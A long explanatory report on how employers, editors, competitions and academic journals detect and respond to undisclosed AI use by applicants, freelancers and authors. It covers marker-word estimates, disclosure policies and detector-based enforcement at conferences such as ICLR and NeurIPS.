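Many employers are trying to hold more interviews by having software conduct them. In Greenhouse's 2026 survey, 52% already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either used them or planned to within a year. Daniel Chait, the company's chief executive, argues that only three in 100 applications reach an interview and that having people conduct more interviews cannot close the gap. Greenhouse promotes voice AI interviews as the solution, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. Of the employers who used AI interviews, 40% said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed.

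An interview conducted by AI lets employers interview more applicants, but it does not prevent hidden AI use. An applicant at home can use one model to answer another's questions, with no human present to notice. Candidates also have complaints. According to Greenhouse, 70% said employers had not clearly told them in advance that AI would be evaluating them, and 51% of those who completed an AI interview never heard back.

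### Paid trials

In a paid trial, the candidate does real work for a few days or weeks before the employer decides whether to hire them. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, has hired this way for many years. Galdin makes a similar suggestion for smaller jobs on freelance sites, where an employer could commission a tenth of the job first.

A work trial largely avoids the question of whether the candidate used AI. The employer sees how the person works with colleagues and responds to criticism, and whether the work is reliable enough for others to depend on. Someone who does all this well with AI will probably keep doing so after being hired.

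A paid work trial of twenty hours at $50 an hour costs $1,000 per person, plus the wages of the staff who supervise it, so an employer might offer one to three finalists but not to everyone on a long list. Trials also favour people with spare time. Someone with a full-time job may have to work evenings or use up holiday, and some employment contracts and visas forbid outside work.

### Whether the replacements predict performance

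The best general evidence comes from a 2022 review in which Sackett and colleagues estimated how strongly different selection methods predict job performance. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer marks the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured interview, the conversation follows no set plan. The last column below gives the chance, calculated from each correlation, that the better-scoring of two random candidates turns out to be the better worker, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves.

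| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance of picking the better of two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Tossing a coin | 0 | 50% |

How much an added interview helps therefore depends on the quality of the interview. In Greenhouse's 2026 survey, 57% of recruiters had added another human interview because of fake or AI-generated applications. If many of these are informal chats, employers may have replaced a test once worth 61% with a conversation worth 56%, and made candidates wait longer.

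These estimates also come from studies done before AI use was widespread. The work samples in them measured what people could do themselves, so 0.33 is too high for an unsupervised test that a chatbot can pass. A structured interview in person has probably kept most of its value because the candidate still has to answer unaided, but one held over video may have lost some. These are inferences, and new studies are needed to measure the change.

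Hume's puzzles may also predict job performance less well, because they lack the tailoring to the job that Sackett and colleagues found useful. Hume reports that early scores agree well with the quality of candidates' past work, and that one of Anthropic's most capable engineers beat every candidate so far. Both results are encouraging, but neither measures how well new hires perform on the job.

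Employers' complaints about recent hires don't establish whether hidden AI use distorts selection. HRreview's *Over half of employers are worried that student use of AI* reports that 48% of employers surveyed by the ISE in 2025 worried that graduates' use of AI overstated their skills, and that employers noticed a gap between performance in selection and performance on the job. The same employers also said lockdowns had left many candidates with less practical experience. Times Higher Education's *Employers fear graduates lack adaptability as AI reshapes work* (2026) reports an ISE poll of 144 organisations in which more than a third of UK employers thought their graduate hires were falling short. This disappointment could come from selection, from education or from jobs that AI is changing.

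An employer could check its own tests by comparing new hires' scores with their performance a year later, but few employers hire enough people to learn much from this. With 50 hires, a test whose true correlation with performance was 0.33 could easily show anything from 0.06 to 0.56. The employer would also have performance data only for the people it hired, who mostly scored well, and that narrow range of scores makes even a good test look weak. A test may also stop working before the year is up, as the second version of Anthropic's test did within months.

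## Portfolios of freelance writers and designers

A take-home test shows what a candidate can do with one task in a few hours. A portfolio, the past work that freelance writers, illustrators and designers present to clients, shows a much wider range. A client can see whether an illustrator draws only faces or also streets and machinery. The applicant's choice of pieces is evidence of taste. If earlier clients paid for the work, someone with money at stake has already judged it good enough.

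A client who trusts a freelancer because others have accepted their work doesn't know how carefully those others judged it. Published articles are also partly the work of editors. In September 2026 Science magazine withdrew an article whose author had impersonated Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist, and had apparently used AI, according to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette. Williams, who saw the first draft, called it "dry, clunky and badly written" and wrote that several rounds of editing had made it publishable. A client who read only the published version would have credited the writer with the editors' skill.

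### The "Margaux Blanchard" articles

In *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*, Tobitt (August 2025) reported that at least six publications had run articles under the byline Margaux Blanchard since April. Most of the articles included quotes from named people whom Press Gazette could not trace, and it found no record of a journalist called Margaux Blanchard.

Wired called its article an AI fabrication, and the free-expression group Index on Censorship concluded that its article "appears to have been written by AI". Business Insider's editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, told staff in a memo published in *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025) that a freelancer had "misrepresented their identity" in two essays. The memo did not mention AI, so it is better evidence of a false identity than of chatbot use.

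Wired's editors relied mainly on the pitch, about couples who marry inside online games such as Minecraft. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* quotes a post in which the magazine's managers wrote that the pitch had all the hallmarks of a great Wired story, and that the writer answered editing notes "promptly and amicably". The story did not get the full fact-check or the second edit by a senior editor that first-time contributors should generally get.

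Other outlets had weaker checks. Naked Politics, a UK site for young people, paid £75 for an article on mental health services that quoted experts nobody could trace. Its founder said the piece had gone through the usual editorial process and that small outlets have limited resources for vetting.

### What gave the writer away

Wired became suspicious when the writer could not supply the information its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human. The magazine withdrew it only after staff looked more closely at the details and exchanged further messages with the writer.

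Jacob Furedi, who edits the reporting magazine Dispatch, received a pitch in August about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators train on human remains. Furedi thought at once that ChatGPT had written it, but otherwise found it the "perfect Dispatch pitch". Gravemont does not exist, and an online search found no such town. When Furedi asked for the public records requests the writer claimed to have made, the writer replied without mentioning them.

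Another editor caught the writer by accident. After turning down a vague pitch, the editor described a made-up example of what the magazine wanted. The writer replied with a reporting plan that included an interview with the made-up example.

Some editors became suspicious because of the style, but they needed facts from outside the text to confirm their suspicions. These are harder to find for personal essays, which may name nobody except the author. Business Insider eventually removed 38 essays. *The fake writers behind those pulled Business Insider essays* (Roush, 2025) summarises the Daily Beast's review of them, which found authors whose children changed age or sex between essays, and author photos that came from elsewhere online. An editor could have found both in a few minutes by reading an author's earlier essays and running an image search.

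### How one acceptance leads to the next

Blanchard's email pitch to Furedi linked to a feature about Disneyland fans on SFGate, a Californian news site. An editor who commented on Press Gazette's story had turned Blanchard down. That editor had received much weaker samples, two academic papers with Blanchard's name pasted over the real authors' names. The editor admitted that bylines in well-known publications might have changed the outcome.

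It is unclear whether earlier bylines swayed Wired, but there is more direct evidence from Policy Options, a Canadian digital magazine. In 2025 it accepted an article by a self-described journalist who had already appeared in other Canadian publications. The Ottawa Citizen, which had run three pieces under the same byline, later concluded that the author did not seem to be a real person. Les Perreaux, the editor-in-chief of Policy Options, called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential" and regretted that the magazine's own decision might have led others to trust the writer.

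A portfolio with several publications can mislead if the editors relied on each other's checks. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 new writers make up their reporting, and a proper check catches eight of them without rejecting anyone honest. Two of the 92 writers who pass are then fabricators, or one in 46. If three editors each check independently, only about one in 1,100 of those who pass all three checks is a fabricator. If the second and third editors simply trust the first, the proportion is still one in 46 after three publications. If the first editor also skips the check, it is one in ten.

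Corrections spread more slowly than the original mistake. Wired published its article in May and withdrew it about two weeks later, saying it did not meet the magazine's editorial standards. The magazine did not explain the fabrication until August, after Press Gazette's story. Meanwhile the other articles stayed online, and the writer could still use one of them to pitch to Dispatch. Outlets have a reason to be vague, since a mistaken public accusation could end an honest writer's career, but a vague note gives the next editor little help in judging the writer.

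The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, nearly made the same mistake with another freelancer in autumn 2025. Its editors decided to commission a story, partly because of the writer's list of publications. The executive editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, then checked and found that three Canadian magazines and newspapers on the list did not believe the writer had ever worked for them, and that a doctor quoted in the pitch had never heard of the writer.

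Hune-Brown then checked the writer's published articles. Several people quoted in them denied giving an interview, and four outlets took articles down. The invented quotes had been hard to spot because they were plausible. One professor said that hers was "the sort of thing I might say". Another expert was not certain whether the conversation had happened, but an actor's publicist confirmed that an interview for a different article had taken place.

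This hurts honest newcomers. Hune-Brown had always tried to answer every thoughtful pitch, but after weeks of checking could not face the rest, which probably included some from promising writers. The Ottawa Citizen now considers new opinion writers only if they live in Ottawa or visit often, and agree to meet a journalist and pose for a photo. The rule will keep out invented people, but it also excludes writers who rarely visit the city, and a resident could still have a chatbot write the column.

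### Real writers and different rules

Writers with real names and careers also use AI without telling their editors, and outlets disagree about whether that matters. In August 2026 the Financial Times added a note to a column whose author had used AI to condense a longer draft, which the paper's editorial code forbids. Less than two weeks later the Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, argued that what matters is whether a piece reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it.

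The Financial Times expects a column's wording to be the author's own, while the Journal asks only that the argument is, so a client who sees columns from both newspapers in a portfolio cannot judge them the same way. Even a publication with strict rules may not tell its writers about them. Crikey, an Australian news site, took down four articles by a contributor who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread and to suggest headings and better phrasing. Its editor-in-chief acknowledged that Crikey had not sent her its guidelines beforehand.

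Press Gazette's list includes only cases that came to light, so it does not show how common undeclared AI is in portfolios. Editors' impressions, such as the "blizzard" of AI pitches that a tabloid desk head describes in City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, do not show this either. Editors notice only clumsy AI use, and they may mistake a dull human pitch for a chatbot's.

### Artists who have to draw on the spot

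Employers of artists face a similar problem but have fewer facts to check, since a picture contains no quotes that an editor could confirm. The chief graphic designer at a mid-size Japanese game studio, who spoke anonymously to the Japanese outlet Daily Shincho, said the studio had hired people who passed off AI images as their own and then could not do the job. The studio now asks applicants to draw something during the interview, as Zotomayor reports in *Mid-size game company in Japan asks potential recruits to draw*.

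This account comes from one unnamed designer, though they had heard of several other companies doing the same. The designer called the exercise a huge hassle for recruiters. It also shows less than a portfolio did, because an hour of drawing proves that applicants can draw, but not that they can keep a style consistent across forty characters or work to a client's brief.

The studio may soon stop looking for unaided skill. According to Video Games Chronicle's *A Japanese game studio now asks art applicants to draw a picture*, senior managers have suggested hiring experts in generative AI instead. Applicants for that job would have good reason to say how they made their portfolios.

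### The prize that the Indie Game Awards withdrew

Art and design competitions matter to portfolios because a prize shows clients that expert judges admired the work. Many competitions now restrict AI, and the Indie Game Awards had one of the strictest rules. When nominations opened, ScreenHub's *The Indie Game Awards 2025* reported that games made with generative AI in any fashion were "strictly ineligible".

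On 18 December 2025, Sandfall Interactive's *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* won the prizes for best game and best debut. The organisers disqualified it two days later, according to The A.V. Club. According to their statement, quoted by GamesBeat, the studio's representatives had agreed when they submitted the game that no generative AI was used to develop it. On the day of the ceremony, Sandfall confirmed that it had used AI art in production. The prizes went to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*, Video Games Chronicle reported.

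The images were a small part of the game. Screenshots from around its launch in April 2025 showed a pillar covered in AI-made posters, and the studio replaced its AI images with custom work within five days. The rule made no allowance for that, since any use counts. The line is therefore clear on paper, although Windows Central argued that the disqualification shows how impossible it is to draw. The declaration is hard to make reliably because a studio's representative can sign it in good faith without knowing about every temporary image a colleague has used.

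A total ban also gives entrants a reason to hide their AI use, because anyone who admits it cannot win. Writers of the Future's *Illustrator Contest Rules* require winners who are caught to repay the money, but this only leaves them where they would have been if they had admitted it.

The integrity policy of D&AD, the British design and advertising awards, lists undisclosed AI-generated work as grounds for disqualification, so entrants who declare it avoid that penalty. For serious breaches, D&AD can also publicise the disqualification and temporarily ban the entrant, which makes hiding AI use riskier than admitting it.

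### Drafts and working files as proof

Competitions and clients increasingly want to see how someone made a piece as well as the result. The organisers of Writers of the Future may ask illustrators for source files or reference materials at any time. LCE Group's *AI Policy* (2026), written for a photography competition, requires entrants to keep their original camera files and treats them as the main evidence.

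| Evidence | What it supports | Cost to an honest applicant | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original camera file | A camera took the picture | None, unless the file is lost | Photograph an AI image on a screen |
| Layered artwork file | The artist built the picture in stages | None, unless the client owns the file or the artist works in one layer | Trace or rebuild an AI image in layers |
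| Drafts and notes | The text developed over time | Little, unless the notes identify confidential sources | Ask a chatbot for rough versions |
| Live exercise | The person can do this unaided now | Hours, and possibly travel | Difficult in person |
| Confirmation from an earlier client or interviewee | The person did the work described | Delay, and some people forget or never reply | Supply false contact details |

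Working files signal authorship, in Spence's sense, because honest makers already have them, while a cheat has to spend time producing them. They don't signal ability, because a poor illustrator has layered files too. The client still has to judge the quality of the picture.

AI has made this evidence weakest for writing, because a chatbot can write a rough first draft as easily as a finished one. One magazine editor pointed out several impossible claims in a submitted 3,000-word article, and the author sent back a new draft within about three hours. Interview records are better evidence, but only if the client checks them. When the editors of The Grind, a Toronto magazine, asked suspicious contributors about their sources in 2025, some supplied fake phone numbers and addresses. An editor should therefore look up the interviewee's contact details independently.

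Judges can reduce the work for entrants and themselves by requesting working files only from a shortlist. Judges at the illustration show run by the magazine 3x3 viewed more than 5,200 images in one year, according to 3x3's *Call for Entries 23* (2026). At ten minutes each, checking the working files for all of them would take more than 860 hours, while checking a shortlist of 200 would take about 33. LCE Group asks only shortlisted photographers for their originals.

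Even then, the evidence may not settle whether an entrant cheated. LCE Group accepts that no single method is certain and decides on the balance of probabilities, choosing whichever explanation is more likely. That is a low standard of proof for an accusation that can damage an artist's reputation for years. If organisers disqualified everyone they thought 60% likely to have cheated, and their estimates were accurate, about four in ten of those people would not have cheated. D&AD tells entrants when it has flagged their work and gives them time to supply more evidence, which matters most to people whose working files are incomplete for innocent reasons.

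For published writing, a client can also email the previous editor to ask what the piece looked like when it arrived, which separates the writer's work from the editor's. Newcomers have no previous editor, and the answer may not reveal who the writer is. Science's editors could have described the weak first draft, but they had dealt with its author only by email and took three months to discover the impersonation.

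## Scientific papers: how many use AI and how many say so

Universities and funders judge scientists by their published papers. Most journals let authors use AI on the text if they say so, usually in the methods section or the acknowledgements, but few authors do. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) estimates that 54% of astronomy papers from 2025 carry traces of AI in their wording, while 0.81% declare it.

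The 0.81% is a fairly reliable count, since a check of 150 papers recorded as having no declaration found no missed declarations. The 54% is an estimate that depends on a guess about how scientists would write today if AI did not exist.

### How the marker-word method works

"Underscore" and its variants appeared in about 3% of biomedical papers in 2022 and nearly 30% in 2025, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025). Researchers use words like this to estimate how many papers had help from AI.

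1. They choose words that a paper on any subject could use, such as "delve" or "pivotal".
2. They measure how often papers used these words before AI could have had much influence. Some researchers use only the years before 2020, and others include everything up to ChatGPT's release.
3. They extend the earlier trend to project how common the words would be now if nobody used AI.
4. They compare the projection with the actual frequency and attribute the excess to AI.

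A word can become more common for reasons other than AI use. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), compared how often words appeared with how often past trends projected they would. During the pandemic, nearly all the words far above trend related to the papers' subject matter, such as "coronavirus" and "remdesivir". In 2024, nearly all of them were style words.

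Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied the method to 1.2 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Their simplest example is the word "these", which in December 2025 appeared in 50% of abstracts (the summaries at the start of papers), against a projected 33%. If the projection is right, at least 17% of abstracts had AI help.

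The true figure must be higher, because some of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Unaided authors leave the word out 67% of the time. If 50 of 100 abstracts lack it, and AI never leaves it out, then about 75 of the abstracts were unaided and the other 25 had AI help. If AI sometimes leaves it out too, more than 25 had help.

Any single word appears in only some AI-assisted papers, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one word from a long list. With enough words, nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain one, so the method's minimum estimate should be close to the true share. They estimate that AI helped with 52% of full papers in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. For passages of equal length, the December figure was 68% in discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32% in methods sections.

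Simpler calculations give much lower figures. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, counted papers that used at least two of eight marker words and found a surplus equal to 12% of all papers published in 2024. This is consistent with the 52% because Gray's figure is a minimum. It leaves out AI-assisted papers that used fewer than two of the words, and those that would have used at least two without AI.

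### Why the projection matters

Saad and Ting counted 38 marker words in the full text of 207,111 astronomy papers from 2015 to mid-2026, adjusting for each paper's length. They used papers from before 2020 to estimate how often unaided authors use these words, and 392 papers that declared AI use to estimate how often AI-assisted authors do.

By 2025 the words appeared 2.6 times as often as in 2015–2019. The estimated share of AI-assisted papers depends on the projection of how common the words would be without AI. As a simplified example, suppose AI-assisted papers use the words 3.6 times as often as unaided ones. If unaided writing has not changed since 2019, 62% of papers are AI-assisted (1.6 divided by 2.6). If unaided authors now use the words 20% more often, the words are only 2.17 times as common as they would be without AI, and the share falls to 45%.

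Saad and Ting ran their full analysis with three projections of how common the words would have become without AI. The words were already becoming more common before 2020, and if that drift continued, 54% of the 2025 papers had AI help. If the drift stopped in 2020, the figure is about 80%. If the words drifted only as much as neutral ones such as "galaxy" and "spectra", the figure is between those two. They prefer the first projection because nothing in the earlier record suggests that the drift would stop. Its 54% estimate has a statistical margin of 8 points either way, and no variation they tried lowered the estimate below 36%. The same projection gives 87% for the first half of 2026.

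The 392 papers add another uncertainty, because authors who declare AI use may write differently from those who use it without saying so. The 54% should be 22 points higher if the declaring authors use marker words twice as heavily as the others, and 4 points lower if they use them half as heavily.

### A test with words AI does not favour

Saad and Ting applied Holzwarth and colleagues' calculation to the astronomy papers they studied. The marker words gave an estimate of 47% AI use for 2025. Ten neutral words, including "galaxy" and "redshift", gave 51%, although neutral words should show no AI use.

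They blame the length of the papers. The typical astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper has more chances to contain any given word. A word that occurs once every 4,500 words on average will appear in 63% of papers of that length and in 76% of papers of 6,400 words. A method that checks only whether a word appears can mistake this increase for AI use.

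This weakens but does not refute the 89% estimate for full biomedical papers. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers that did not vary in length, so the test could not have revealed the problem. Their estimate for full papers also depends on the small share of papers without marker words. In the word list they used to compare countries, 83% of papers already contained at least one marker word in 2022, and 95% did in 2025. If 84% of papers were projected to contain one in 2025 without AI, the method would estimate AI use at about 68%, but with a projection of 90%, the estimate would be 50%.

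Estimates from abstracts are safer because abstracts stay short. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate AI use in biomedical abstracts at 53% for 2025 as a whole and 68% for December. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) applied a similar method to abstracts from before ChatGPT, where the correct figure is zero, and found a false excess of at most 2.9 percentage points.

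In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) found that 31 marker words appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words in 2025 engineering abstracts, about twice the 27.0 that their trend predicted. Four equally formal control words that models do not favour, such as "moreover" and "holistic", fell below their trend.

Surveys provide a rough check on estimates made from the texts. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used AI for help with writing. Together, this evidence makes it likely that more than half of the papers published in 2025 in biomedicine and astronomy were worded with some help from AI, though the case for nearly nine in ten is weaker.

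### Why the traces fade

Marker words are becoming a less reliable sign of AI use. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted astronomy papers used these words 3.5 times as often as unaided papers in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026.

Authors are part of the reason, because they can delete a word like "delve" or tell the model not to use it. Several studies of AI vocabulary appeared in March and April 2024, and the words they publicized soon stopped spreading. "Delve" has since fallen back towards its old frequency in astronomy, while the less well-known "underscore" and "notably" were still becoming more common in 2026.

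The models change as well. In engineering abstracts, "crucial" fell by 21% and "showcase" by 34% between the first and second halves of 2025, while "paradigm" rose by 78%. Lee found that Korean marker words changed with new generations of models. These two causes are hard to separate because authors and models were changing at the same time.

As marker words fade from AI-assisted papers, AI use can seem to fall even if it hasn't. Suppose half of all papers have AI help in both 2023 and 2026, but AI-assisted papers use marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023 and only 1.5 times as often in 2026. The average paper would then contain 2.25 times the normal number of marker words in 2023 and 1.25 times in 2026. Anyone who still assumed the 2023 rate would conclude that only 10% of papers had AI help in 2026. Saad and Ting avoid this error by measuring the words each quarter in papers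 that declare AI use, which works only as long as some authors keep declaring it.

The opposite risk is that people pick up the vocabulary themselves. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words typical of ChatGPT are entering spontaneous speech. A scientist who has read a lot of AI-written prose may write "underscore" without using a chatbot. Holzwarth and colleagues believe this effect is smaller and slower than direct editing by AI, but it will grow with time.

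### Journal policies and what they achieved

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the rules of 5,114 leading journals. About 70% had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and 2 allowed it without disclosure. They then estimated AI use in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025, and found that it grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

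Most of the policies were not meant to curb AI writing, although the title calls this a failure to curb it. A journal that permits AI editing and asks for a declaration has no reason to expect less AI editing. A fairer test is whether authors declare it, and by that measure the policies did badly. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 that He and Bu could read in full, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing. About two thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a policy. Since 70% of journals had one, that is roughly what one would expect if policies made no difference.

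The share of papers that disclosed AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. He and Bu estimate that, by then, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. They did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect papers already in preparation. The 0.1% may also be too low for journals in general. Cokyasar notes that the full texts came mostly from open-access versions, which leaves out many articles from Elsevier, whose authors disclose more often.

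### Disclosure depends on how journals ask

Disclosure rates vary enormously, and they tend to be higher where authors meet a direct question or a space to fill in.

| Papers | How authors were asked | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Many fields, since 2023 (He and Bu) | Mostly by a rule in the journal's guidelines | 0.1% |
| Astronomy, 2025 (Saad and Ting) | Varies by journal | 0.81% |
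| Engineering, 2025 (Cokyasar) | Varies by publisher | 3.7% |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, 2024 | Had to disclose and describe any use on submission | 5.7% |
| Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | In a submission checklist or in the paper | 40% |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026 | In the paper and on the submission form | 64% |

EMNLP is a language technology conference, and ICLR is a machine learning conference. Their authors probably use AI more than most scientists and feel less embarrassed about it, so how authors were asked cannot explain the whole gap between 5.7% and 64%.

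The engineering articles allow a better comparison because they come from one field and one year. Elsevier asks authors to include a separate declaration about generative AI in the manuscript, and 7.0% of its articles had one. The share was 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at IEEE and at Wiley, and zero at two chemistry publishers. Elsevier published 79 of the 98 articles with a declaration, and the rate for the field excluding Elsevier was 1.3%. Elsevier's authors are unlikely to use AI five times as much as Wiley's, so Elsevier's request for a declaration probably explains most of the difference.

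Most authors who use AI don't disclose it, even when they are required to answer a question about it. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%) to BMJ Group, a publisher of medical journals, disclosed AI use between April and November 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 31% of biomedical abstracts and 52% of full papers that year were written with help from AI. If submissions to BMJ Group were typical, only between one in nine and one in five authors who used AI said so. Some of the others may have thought that correcting grammar did not count, and some may have feared for their reputations, as programmers who use AI do.

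### What researchers want disclosed

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it is to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks, from 1 (need not disclose) to 5 (should always disclose). Creating synthetic data sets got the highest rating, 4.02, while proposing new hypotheses got 3.54 and writing or editing code got 2.96. Editing a paper for readability got less than 2.5, which put it among the tasks that rarely need disclosure. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work with loose supervision.

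Authors mostly disclose the AI uses their colleagues care least about. Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model to extract 13,867 disclosure statements from the two conferences and sort them by task.

| Task | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the paper | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Writing or editing code | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Creating synthetic data sets | 2.1% | 2.5% |

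The mismatch does not prove that authors hide the more serious uses, because almost every paper needs editing and few need synthetic data. Authors may also find it easier to admit to uses that most people accept. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes a Nature survey of 5,229 academics in which more than 90% accepted AI for editing and translation under at least some conditions. The 109 computer scientists had volunteered to answer questions about disclosure, so they may care about it more than their colleagues do.

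Many statements also give readers little information. Although 71% of respondents wanted authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work in the statement, authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements. About half of the ICLR statements listed things the authors had not used AI for, the detail respondents valued least.

One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In its three paragraphs, the authors said that a model had polished the language but had no part in the ideas or methods, and that they took full responsibility for the text. The statement included everything the respondents wanted. Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected that the papers shared authors, but they did not, and an AI detector rated the statement as AI-written. Some of the 95 may have described their AI use accurately by luck, but readers cannot tell which, so they learn little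 from the statement about how AI was used in any one paper.

Vague rules are partly to blame. Only 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had guidelines on disclosure, and none of the four major societies behind many of these conferences specified what details a statement should contain. ICLR has since made its rules for 2027 more precise. Authors must include a section on AI use, which does not count towards the page limit. They get a model statement and a list of research tasks that shows how necessary it is to disclose AI use in each. The list should help authors who are unsure what to disclose, but the model statement may make identical declarations even more common.

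### ICLR's threat to reject papers

ICLR's original rules for 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model, and penalties could include desk rejection (rejection without review). In November 2025, after complaints about AI-written submissions, the organisers announced that they would desk-reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. They said they would use detectors to find suspicious papers but, because of the risk of false accusations, would act only if a senior volunteer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

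In March 2026 the organisers reported that they had desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds. They enforced the AI rules on papers largely by looking for references to publications that do not exist (ICLR, 2026). Software flagged suspicious references, and at least three people checked each flagged paper because the software made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference.

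About 6,900 submissions had no disclosure statement. Not all of the 779 rejections were for undisclosed AI use, but even if they had been, an author who said nothing would have had about an 11% chance of rejection. In practice the organisers rejected papers for carelessness, such as leaving in an invented reference, even when the author had disclosed AI use. An author who used AI for most of a paper without saying so ran little risk of being rejected for it if they had checked the references.

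NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, set stricter rules in 2026 for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and had to state how they had used it. The organisers ran a detector on the 969 submissions and announced that they would desk-reject 178, according to NeurIPS's *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*. They normally rejected a paper on that evidence alone only if the detector flagged at least 90% of its passages as AI-written. The threshold fell to 50% if the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing, and the organisers rejected 22 papers on that basis.

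The lower threshold gives authors a reason to admit using AI, which most disclosure rules don't. A paper that scored 60% was excluded only if its author had not declared AI use. But the arrangement depends on the detector being right, because an author who truthfully reported no AI use would also face the lower threshold.

### What the traces cannot show

Marker words show that AI probably affected the wording of many papers, but they show little about what it did. Saad and Ting count an author who used a language model to fix the grammar in a single section, but not one who had AI write the analysis code and then described the results unaided. Almost all the astronomy declarations mention grammar, clarity or language editing, but authors who had AI write whole sections may be less willing to declare it. He and Bu acknowledge that they cannot distinguish permitted polishing from AI-generated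 text.

Lee found a partial way to tell light polishing from heavier AI use. Lee had language models produce 1,437 Korean abstracts, instructing them to draft some and edit others, and compared their vocabulary with that of published abstracts from 2026. Light polishing could not have produced the published vocabulary even if every author had used it, but drafting or thorough rewriting could have if AI had done it for roughly two thirds or more of the abstracts. This suggests that many authors let AI do more than correct their grammar, at least in Korean abstracts. The result depends on the instructions Lee chose, and an abstract that AI rewrote from an author's own draft may still contain only the author's ideas.

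These estimates also describe groups of papers and cannot show whether a particular paper was written with AI help. If 54% of papers had such help, an editor who picks one at random knows only that the odds are about even. Many people used the word "pivotal" before 2022, so an editor who accuses an author because of a few words will often be wrong.

### What fluent prose told editors

Editors lose evidence of competence only if fluent prose was evidence of it, and fluency partly reflected where the author came from. In 2022, 92% of biomedical papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one word from Holzwarth and colleagues' list, compared with 79% of papers from other countries. By 2025 the shares were 96% and 95%, so the absence of these words was no longer a clue that an author had learned English as a foreign language. Estimated AI use in 2025 was much higher outside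 the English-speaking countries, at 72% compared with 37%.

Losing that clue probably harms editors as little as corrected English harmed employers. Juzek and Ward suggest, in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), that models may have learned to overuse certain words because people took them for a sign of quality. Any editor who also judged quality by those words now learns less from them.

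Prose could also show how carefully an author had thought. An experienced reader notices when a paper claims more than its data support, and words such as "may" and "suggests" show where the author has doubts. Cokyasar found that after ChatGPT's release, words that soften a claim fell 13% below their trend in engineering abstracts, while words such as "clearly" and "substantially" rose 20% above theirs. The softening words did not decline in the articles themselves. If AI is making abstracts sound more certain than their authors are, an editor who reads only the abstract learns less about the authors' judgement and may be misled about the result.

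Mirończuk argues that what matters is whether authors can understand, justify and defend the claims in their papers, and that a declaration of AI use does not show this. An author who used AI for the first draft may know the study's weaknesses better than one who wrote every word but copied a statistical method without understanding it. Editors can better check this understanding by asking authors for their data and code. Follow-up questions also help, as they do after a take-home test, but an author who answers in writing can pass them to a chatbot.

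## AI detectors: a test at ten cancer journals

Marker words can show how a whole field's writing has changed, but an editor has to judge individual manuscripts, and AI detectors assess one text at a time. To check how far it could trust a detector, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), a US society that publishes research journals, ran a commercial one called Pangram on its own files. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, analysed 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewer comments that ten AACR journals received from 2021 through 2024.

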